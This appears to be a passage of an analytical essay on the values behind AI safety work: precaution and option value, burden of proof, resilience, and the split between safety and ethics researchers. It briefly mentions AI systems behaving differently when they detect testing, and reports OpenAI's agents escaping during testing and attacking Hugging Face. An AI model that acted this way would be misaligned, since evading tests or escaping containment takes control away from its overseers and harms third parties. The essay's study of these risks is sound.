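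Real research would probably be informative but imperfect. If the study would detect a dangerous system with probability *s* and never raised a false alarm, waiting would be worth 40 + 50*s*. That is more than the 45 from building now whenever *s* is above 10%, so even a fairly poor study would justify the delay. False alarms make waiting less attractive. If the study detected half of dangerous systems but also flagged one safe system in five, waiting would be worth 46, hardly better than building now.

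The result also depends on the loss being permanent. If the company could switch off a dangerous system after losing only 20, building now would be worth 94. The company would then do better to learn by using the system, as people do with most new products.

Amodei's change of mind fits this example closely because he came to expect researchers to learn more from a pause. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* quotes his conclusion that the risks now require "even more prudence".

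Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, still thinks a slowdown would achieve nothing. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he argues that only a worldwide ban on superintelligence would prevent the threat, though he would let other AI development continue. If the company would learn nothing from a delay, it has to choose between building now and never building. With the numbers above, never building is better if the chance of disaster exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. Miotti could therefore favour a ban without giving the loss any more weight than Amodei does.

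Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, also opposes "waiting for another warning shot", a different kind of delay in which governments wait to regulate while companies keep building. A small disaster might teach governments a great deal, but they couldn't be sure the next one would be small.

### A value or a decision rule

People who disagree strongly about how likely a disaster is can still agree on a delay that settles whether AI is safe. In the example, waiting to find out is better than building now if the chance of disaster is above 0.5%, and better than never building if it is below 95%. People who disagree about how bad the disaster would be can also agree to wait. With a 5% chance of disaster, anyone who puts the loss above 100 should wait, whether she has in mind a decade of lost medical progress or everyone who might ever live.

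This agreement can disappear if people would learn very little from the delay. Suppose the study would catch only 1 in 100 dangerous systems. Someone who puts the loss at 1,000 should then build now, while someone who puts it at 10,000 should never build. With a good study, they would have agreed on what to do and had no reason to notice that their values differed.

Used this way, precaution is a decision rule. It affects how people do their work, but it has nothing to do with whether the work is worth doing. For example, a burglar can be as careful as a surgeon about mistakes he can't undo.

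Irreversibility can also have a moral meaning. Every loss is irreversible in the sense that nobody can turn back time, so *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) distinguishes two narrower uses of the word. Environmental economists use it when discussing the value of keeping options open, as in the example of the AI company. Environmental ethicists use it for losses that differ in kind from others, such as the loss of a species that no amount of money could replace. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) extends the distinction to medicine and public health.

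A researcher who applied the ethicists' idea to people might think that human extinction would be worse than the same number of deaths spread over many generations, because it would also end every language, religion and family. She wouldn't have to be a longtermist, because her reason doesn't depend on how many people might live in the future. A colleague who cares only about the people who would die could reject her reason and still agree to a delay.

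People may also give extra weight to the worst case for either of two reasons, as *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* explains. Someone who is averse to ambiguity assumes the worst because she doesn't know the exact probabilities. Someone who is averse to risk gives more weight to bad outcomes even when he knows the probabilities. If a perfect study showed that the chance of disaster was exactly 1%, the first person would no longer have a reason to be pessimistic, but the second would still want extra protection. These attitudes concern only uncertainty, so both people would need some other belief to judge which outcomes were bad.

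### Who has to show that an AI system is safe

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and their co-authors use precautionary reasoning in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, 2024). They want developers to have to show that powerful AI systems are safe, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do for their products. They argue against presuming these systems safe until someone proves otherwise, because current tests can easily miss problems and governments may not develop enough expertise in time. A developer would present a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks are within acceptable limits.

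*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, adds an argument from a dispute over nuclear weapons. In 1995 the International Court of Justice refused New Zealand's request to continue its case against French nuclear tests. Judge Weeramantry, who dissented, thought it logical to reverse the burden of proof when damage might be irreversible, because the party threatening the damage may hold most of the information about it. The paper applies this reasoning to AI developers, who should understand the dangers of their products before selling them.

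The comparison is imperfect, because AI companies don't fully understand how their own models work. But they have the models and the training records, so outsiders usually know even less. Amodei and Altman have promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and an editorial in The Indian Express proposes that governments make this compulsory to narrow the gap.

Shifting the burden of proof achieves little until someone decides how much proof is enough. If a system passes 300 independent tests without a failure, a statistician can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 1% of the time. To show in this way that the risk was below three in a million, the limit Arthur Compton suggested for the first atomic test, a company would need about a million tests without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble real use, and an AI system might behave differently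 if it detected that it was being tested. Unless researchers find a better method than counting successful tests, a standard that strict would amount to a ban.

The timing of safety precautions also matters. Before training one of the largest models, a developer covered by California's SB 1047 bill would have had to secure it against theft, make sure it could be shut down completely, and write a safety plan. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and take "reasonable care" to prevent it. These duties required much less than proof of safety, but the governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

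Rules that apply only before release would come too late for a system that escaped during testing, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. Newer proposals therefore focus on development. Miotti reports that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 that would ban superintelligence in the UK and require the government to seek an international ban. The safety condition in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence also puts the burden of proof on those who want to build it.

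The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more reserved and doesn't recommend a policy. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may commit themselves to rules that don't work, while governments that wait for better evidence may leave people unprotected. This fits the option-value example, except that in the report's account a premature rule can also be hard to undo.

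### When every option carries a risk

Sunstein objects to the strong precautionary principle mainly because it "leads in no direction at all". Regulation and inaction both carry risks, so a rule against creating any risk forbids both. A government that blocks an AI system for diagnosing cancer prevents the system's mistakes, but patients will still suffer from their doctors' mistakes.

He thinks people overlook this because they focus on one danger at a time. They mind losses more than missed gains, trust nature more than technology, and worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. They also tend to neglect probabilities and the side effects of regulation. Someone who has just read about the Hugging Face attack can easily imagine rogue AI agents but may find it harder to imagine a patient who would have lived if a new drug had arrived sooner.

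Some people also use precaution for their own ends. Sunstein's example is European farmers, who invoked it to keep out American competitors more likely to grow genetically modified crops. A large AI company could similarly welcome a rule requiring expensive proof of safety if its smaller rivals couldn't afford to comply.

These are good reasons to reject a rule against all risks, but most AI safety researchers don't need such a rule. The Rio principle allows governments to compare costs, and Gardiner's conditions exclude most everyday decisions. Sunstein himself accepts that it can make sense to spend money to prevent an unlikely disaster. The biases he describes don't always make people too cautious. Nobody remembers a human extinction, so people may find it harder to imagine than a plane crash and worry about it too little.

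Caution can also cause permanent losses. Patients can die while waiting for a cure, and a government that sets up worldwide surveillance to enforce a pause may never dismantle it. Suppose waiting carries a probability *q* of permanent surveillance, which would also be a loss of 1,000. Even if the researchers find out whether the AI system is safe, waiting is then worth 90 − 1,000*q*, which is less than the value of building now if *q* is above 4.5%.

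Supporters of a pause can reply that governments could reduce this danger by inspecting only the largest data centres and giving the law an expiry date. These measures would help, though an expiry date works only if the government respects it. People who oppose every irreversible outcome equally couldn't choose between permanent tyranny and permanent loss of control to AI. To decide which is worse, they would need a view about lives, freedom or something else they value.

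Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should aim for resilience instead of trying to keep dangerous AI from existing. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through society gradually, as electricity did, and that people will have time to adapt. They want governments to prepare to limit harm and recover from it, including through better cyber defences, better incident reporting and stronger democratic institutions.

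They also think tight controls could make society more fragile. If governments allowed only a few companies to build advanced AI, everyone would depend on a few models, and one fault could affect them all. If AI turned out to be an ordinary technology, drastic measures against superintelligence would have done needless harm.

In the option-value example, building now would be better than waiting if resilience reduced the loss from 1,000 to less than 100, even if the researchers could find out for certain whether the system was safe. This argument is strong for fraud, software faults and most cyberattacks, because people can repair the damage. But no preparation would allow people to recover from their own extinction, and it would be very hard to recover from a takeover by an AI system that could stop them.

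Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a takeover is likely, so their main disagreement with most safety researchers is about facts. Both sides can support better cyber defences, which would be useful whether or not a takeover is likely. For the same reason, some people who worry about superintelligence like Buterin's idea of speeding up defensive technology. The two sides disagree most about restricting who may build powerful models, which Narayanan and Kapoor think would reduce resilience.

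### Caution about irreversible outcomes against the four checks

The weak principle nearly passes on extent. None of the main groups seems to think governments should ignore a possible catastrophe just because scientists are unsure about it. The scientists who signed the London statement recommended delaying dangerous open-weight models, which developers can't recall. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to accept only a tiny risk of losing control. The strong principle probably fails. Some techno-optimists would rather accept a moderate risk than wait for proof of safety, especially if they expected a less careful rival to go first.

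Permanence is rarely a person's whole reason for working on AI safety. Someone who fears that AI will kill her children is afraid of their deaths and has little reason to mention that death is irreversible. To find out whether permanence matters to a researcher, an interviewer could ask whether she would still do this work if people could fully repair the damage from AI within ten years. If she would move to another problem, permanence is at least part of her motivation.

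AI safety researchers also share their caution about irreversible harm with people in other fields. Ecologists apply the same caution to endangered species, and drug regulators make companies provide evidence of safety before selling a medicine.

Precaution is a useful guide when one option is permanent, another isn't, and people would learn something by waiting. Researchers with very different values can then recommend the same delay, so precaution is a good basis for what Haas called a common policy enterprise. It is a much less useful guide when both options could be permanent, as with tyranny and loss of control.

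## Justice and harms that AI already causes

A family that loses its home because a faulty algorithm stopped its benefits may never get the home back. AI ethics researchers regularly study irreversible harms of this sort, but few AI safety researchers have them in mind. If concern for justice motivates people in both fields, safety researchers share a value with ethics researchers who are among effective altruism's strongest opponents.

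### What AI ethics researchers value

AI ethics researchers disagree about plenty, but four concerns come up often in their work:

- Fair treatment: people in the same situation should get the same decision. Vox gives the example of a system that refuses women a credit limit it would grant to a man with identical qualifications.
- Accountability: someone should have to explain a decision, answer for it and put it right.
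- Freedom from domination: nobody should have to live at the mercy of a company or government that answers to no one, even one that happens to treat them well.
- A voice for those affected: people should have a say in how others use AI on them.

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) sets out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions. It bases the organisation's moral principles on justice and autonomy. AlgorithmWatch has looked into discrimination by algorithms, the conditions of workers who train AI, and the spread of data centres into European communities. Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) also studies the industry's dependence on poorly paid workers, many of them from the Global South, according to TIME. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object to the emphasis on artificial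 general intelligence as the field's goal and want more people to take part in setting research goals.

AI ethics and AI safety researchers both try to explain how AI systems reach decisions, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found that they want the explanations for different purposes. Ethics researchers want people to be able to hold someone to account when a system fails, while safety researchers want to prevent the failure. If a bank refuses a woman a loan, she may want an explanation so that she can challenge the refusal, even if her complaint doesn't help the next applicant.

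### Diversion and objectionable ideals

Ethics researchers criticize work on existential risk mainly for taking attention and money away from people AI is already harming, and for carrying objectionable ideals.

Gebru and Émile Torres trace much of the drive to build AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century in a 2024 paper, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) presents to a wider audience. They say that the movement's prejudices, such as racism and contempt for disabled people, remain widespread among people trying to build AGI, and that these people use the language of safety to avoid accountability. They also argue that engineers can't properly test a system that is meant to do everything, because nobody has defined what it is for. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they advise building systems with a well-defined scope instead.

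Loi and colleagues make the diversion charge in more detail. They take long-term risks seriously but object to longtermist arithmetic, in which a small chance of preventing extinction can outweigh violations of the human rights of people alive now. In their view, benefits to other people can't simply cancel a rights violation. They also suspect that longtermists neglect complicated routes to disaster. For example, human rights abuses could weaken democracy and make governments less able to cooperate, leaving them unable to deal with an existential threat. As a sign of where the money goes, they cite $336 million that Coefficient Giving has directed to AI safety research.

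They add that talk of extinction suits AI companies, which keep their profits if AI stays under control and would have no use for them if it kills everyone. This argument is weak against researchers who want governments to ban superintelligence, since a ban would cost the companies far more than a fairness audit would. It would apply better to a company that funded research on a distant danger while fighting a law against biased systems.

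### How safety researchers reply

Some safety researchers make the same accusation against AI ethics researchers. Vox reported in 2022 that many people in alignment regarded ethics work at the big AI companies as glorified public relations that did nothing to change the direction of AI development. They often said the same about one another's work. Many ethics researchers complained that corporate cultures prevented them from doing more.

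A more constructive reply is that the two kinds of research help each other. A company that can't tell why its model discriminates probably can't tell whether the model is deceiving it either. Vox compares the field with climate science, where people who study today's heatwaves don't usually condemn people who study worst-case warming. But the comparison works best when both kinds of research have enough money and attention, and Vox partly blames the quarrel in AI on scarcity.

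Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants to test whether warnings about extinction make people care less about present harms (*Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, 2025). People who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. This is good evidence against the charge that such warnings divert attention from present harms, as far as public opinion is concerned.

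However, the participants didn't have to divide a budget, as officials and donors do. Britain's AI Security Institute dropped bias from its research agenda but kept its work on loss of control. Critics had feared this kind of outcome, although ministers said the reason for the change was national security. It is less clear whether the $336 million came at the expense of ethics research, because donors who give to AI safety out of fear of extinction might otherwise have funded pandemic research or spent the money on themselves.

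The complaint about ideals applies to only part of the field. A safety researcher who never wanted AGI and worries mainly about her children can accept everything Gebru and Torres say about eugenics. Gebru and Torres advise companies to build only systems with a defined purpose, and Nate Soares would presumably welcome it if companies did so. His reason is fear of extinction, while Gebru and Torres oppose AGI as an ill-defined goal that concentrates power.

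### How separate the two fields are

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* measures the division by looking at who writes papers with whom. The researchers used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then built a network linking co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

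| Measure of separation | Observed | Expected if field made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborations between people in the same field | 83.1% | About 51% |
| Pairs of safety and ethics researchers within five links of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% |
| Shortest routes between the fields that pass through the best-connected 5% of researchers | 88.1% | 86.4% |

The 51% is not in the paper but follows from its figures for each field. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their collaborations within their own field, and ethics researchers had 68.2%. Both groups show a strong preference for their own field compared with the 51% baseline. The difference in the number of pairs within five links is smaller. The last row provides very little evidence about the division, because a few well-connected people would link most of the others in this network whichever field they belonged to.

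The method probably exaggerates the separation. It classifies people by the keywords in their papers, so co-authors will often get the same label just because they share a paper. Of the 4,564 people with at least two papers, 27% wrote only about safety, 22% wrote only about ethics, and 51% had a mixed record.

Even a perfect count of joint papers wouldn't measure values, because people often write with whoever works nearby or uses the same methods. Heart surgeons and cancer specialists seldom write papers together, but both want their patients to live. An engineer who wants AGI soon and one who wants it banned could test the same model and publish the results together. The study describes what it measured as social and institutional separation.

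*Studying People to Study AI* offers more direct evidence about values, from a survey of 93 safety and ethics experts and interviews with 17. The questions were mainly about research with human participants, such as experiments and interviews. Technical researchers saw less advantage in such research than those who study AI's place in society, and they worked with other disciplines less often. But researchers across disciplines largely agreed on how serious four dangers were, and gave high ratings to both biased decisions and human extinction. One interviewee thought the two fields used different methods but "the mental structure is the same". Another said "the safety groups have money and presence".

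Most participants were recruited through the conference of an association that tries to bring safety and ethics together, so people who consider the other field worthless probably did not attend. Ratings of danger are also ambiguous evidence about values. One expert can rate biased decisions a high risk because they are unjust, and another because they might cause unrest.

### Proposals for common ground

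Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to unite the two fields by defining AI safety as the prevention of harm from AI. Funders and governments would then judge every project by how much harm it was likely to prevent. Work on catastrophes would come first only if it prevented the most harm, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini doubt. They point out that a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training data. They also want the two fields to publish in the same places and AI companies to merge their ethics and safety teams.

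Nearly everyone in both fields wants to prevent harm, so this proposal would unite them around a real value. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini concede that much ethics research has other aims, such as making power legitimate and getting justice for people whom AI has already harmed. For example, a city might use an algorithm to allocate public housing. The algorithm makes fewer mistakes than the officials it replaced, but applicants it rejects can't find out why or appeal. Someone who cares only about reducing harm should approve, but many ethics researchers would object because the city has become less accountable.

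Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggested in 2021 that researchers with short-term concerns and those with long-term concerns could cooperate on particular policies without settling their theoretical differences, in what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement. Such an agreement may be all they need to support a law that makes companies report accidents, but it wouldn't show that they shared a value.

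Atoosa Kasirzadeh gives safety researchers a reason of their own to care about present harms. She distinguishes a sudden takeover by a superintelligence from a gradual process in which surveillance, manipulation and inequality weaken a society until a shock makes it collapse. If she is right, someone who fears only extinction should support work on the harms of surveillance now. But that support would depend on surveillance making society less stable. If a surveillance system oppressed a small minority without destabilizing society, an ethics researcher would still have a reason to oppose it, but someone who fears only extinction would not.

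The most recent proposal, from Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, is more modest. It would connect the problems that the two fields work on without trying to merge their communities or worldviews. They collected 3,550 papers, about half from AI safety and half from AI ethics, and found shared concerns about opaque systems, misleading benchmarks, misuse and weak regulation. Safety papers had also become more like ethics papers over the years, although this may just be because AI writing tools are making scientific prose more alike. The fields still had big differences, such as that ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects in designing it, which safety researchers almost never do. One of the two researchers sorted all the papers, using only titles and abstracts, so someone else might sort them differently.

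Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh connect the two fields' problems but leave open whether their values are compatible. They say that studying worldviews would take extensive sociological and anthropological work, and they exclude cases where the fields have incompatible goals. They have therefore found work that people with different values could share, which is useful but falls under what Haas called a common policy enterprise. They expect shared problems to bring the communities closer eventually. This may well happen, since colleagues often come to care about the same things, but it hasn't been shown yet. They also admit that a compromise can go wrong if a company uses it to look responsible without changing much.

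### Why each side worries about corporate power

People in both fields worry that AI will give a few companies too much power, but they usually give different reasons:

| | AI safety researchers | AI ethics researchers |
|---|---|---|
| What they fear | A company loses control of its AI, or a few people use obedient AI to seize power | A company escapes democratic control and harms its workers, users and neighbours |
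| Whom they want to protect | Everyone whom a disaster could kill or disempower | Mainly people whom AI already harms, especially those with little power |
| What they want auditors to examine | Dangerous abilities and poor security | Discrimination, working conditions and ways to complain |

Safety researchers and ethics researchers could both support a law requiring outside audits of the largest AI companies, but they might disagree about publishing the results. A safety researcher may want to keep a dangerous ability secret so that criminals can't exploit it, while an ethics researcher may want the people the company affects to read the whole report. They could agree to publish everything except the technical details, because neither wants to help criminals or protect the company.

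A better test of their values is how they would judge a company that treats its workers well, discriminates against nobody and is certain never to lose control of its AI, but runs most of the economy and answers to no one. An ethics researcher who values freedom from domination would still object, and so would a safety researcher who wants the public to have a say. A safety researcher who wants only to prevent deaths would have no objection. Jacob Coxon, who thought AI companies had no right to gamble with other people's lives, sounds much like the ethics researchers here. Some members of both fields therefore share a value as well as a policy, though others in AI safety reject a public veto.

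### Dividing a grant

Agreement is harder when money is limited. Suppose a fund can afford only one of two projects. A legal project would help 20,000 families challenge an algorithm that wrongly stopped their benefits, and prevent 50 deaths from poverty and illness. A safety project would lower the chance that AI kills everyone by one in 10 million. With 8.2 billion people alive, that would save 820 lives on average.

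Someone who simply counts lives will choose the safety project unless she doubts the estimate. If the safety project lowered the risk by only one in a billion, it would save about 8 lives on average, and the legal project would be better. The disagreement so far is about evidence, since Loi and colleagues would press this doubt on the grounds that the probability of an unprecedented event is an expert's opinion, not a measured frequency.

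Even if everyone accepts the figure of 820, an ethics researcher might still choose the legal project because the government has wronged these families and owes them a remedy. If she is weighing lives, she must count each of the 50 deaths as more than 16 times as important as each of the 820. Or she may refuse to weigh them because she believes that benefits to other people can't make up for a violation of basic rights.

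A safety researcher could answer that the 820 are victims of injustice too, since AI companies would be imposing a risk on them without asking. Justice is then a reason for both projects, but the researchers disagree about what it requires. The ethics researcher can reply that the families have a stronger claim because someone has already harmed them, while the safety researcher thinks it is just as important to stop a wrong before it happens.

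They could also ask the people affected to choose. The families would probably vote for the legal project, but everyone else is at risk from AI too and could also claim a vote. The fund might avoid the choice by paying for better tools to inspect models, which could reveal both bias and deception. That would be a good use of the money, but the families would still need lawyers.

### Justice against the four checks

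Most safety researchers would probably accept a weak principle of justice, that AI should not treat people unfairly and that someone should be accountable when it does, so it probably passes the extent check. Longtermists, techno-optimists and national-security experts could all accept it without changing their outlook, and Chinese policy documents list fairness alongside safety. But no survey discussed so far included a direct question about it for safety researchers. A stronger principle, that correcting present injustice comes before reducing a small risk of catastrophe, fails the check. Longtermists reject it, and so does anyone who would choose the safety project in order to save more of the people alive today.

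Concern for justice seems to motivate many ethics researchers but fewer safety researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that hardly any of the safety papers they reviewed dealt with reducing bias. But research topics are only a rough guide to motives. Some safety researchers who object to companies taking risks without public consent are also appealing to justice, even if they don't use the word.

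Concern for justice distinguishes ethics researchers from safety researchers more than it distinguishes both groups from outsiders. Trade unions, civil rights lawyers and consumer groups also care about justice, and many have worked on it for much longer.

The strong principle would settle the grant in favour of the families. Safety researchers could more easily accept the weak one, but it wouldn't settle the grant, because it doesn't specify how much risk of catastrophe people should accept for the sake of fairer decisions today. The weak principle gives clearer guidance when a company wants to impose a serious danger on people who have had no say. It counts against going ahead, whether the danger is a biased benefits system or a superintelligence.
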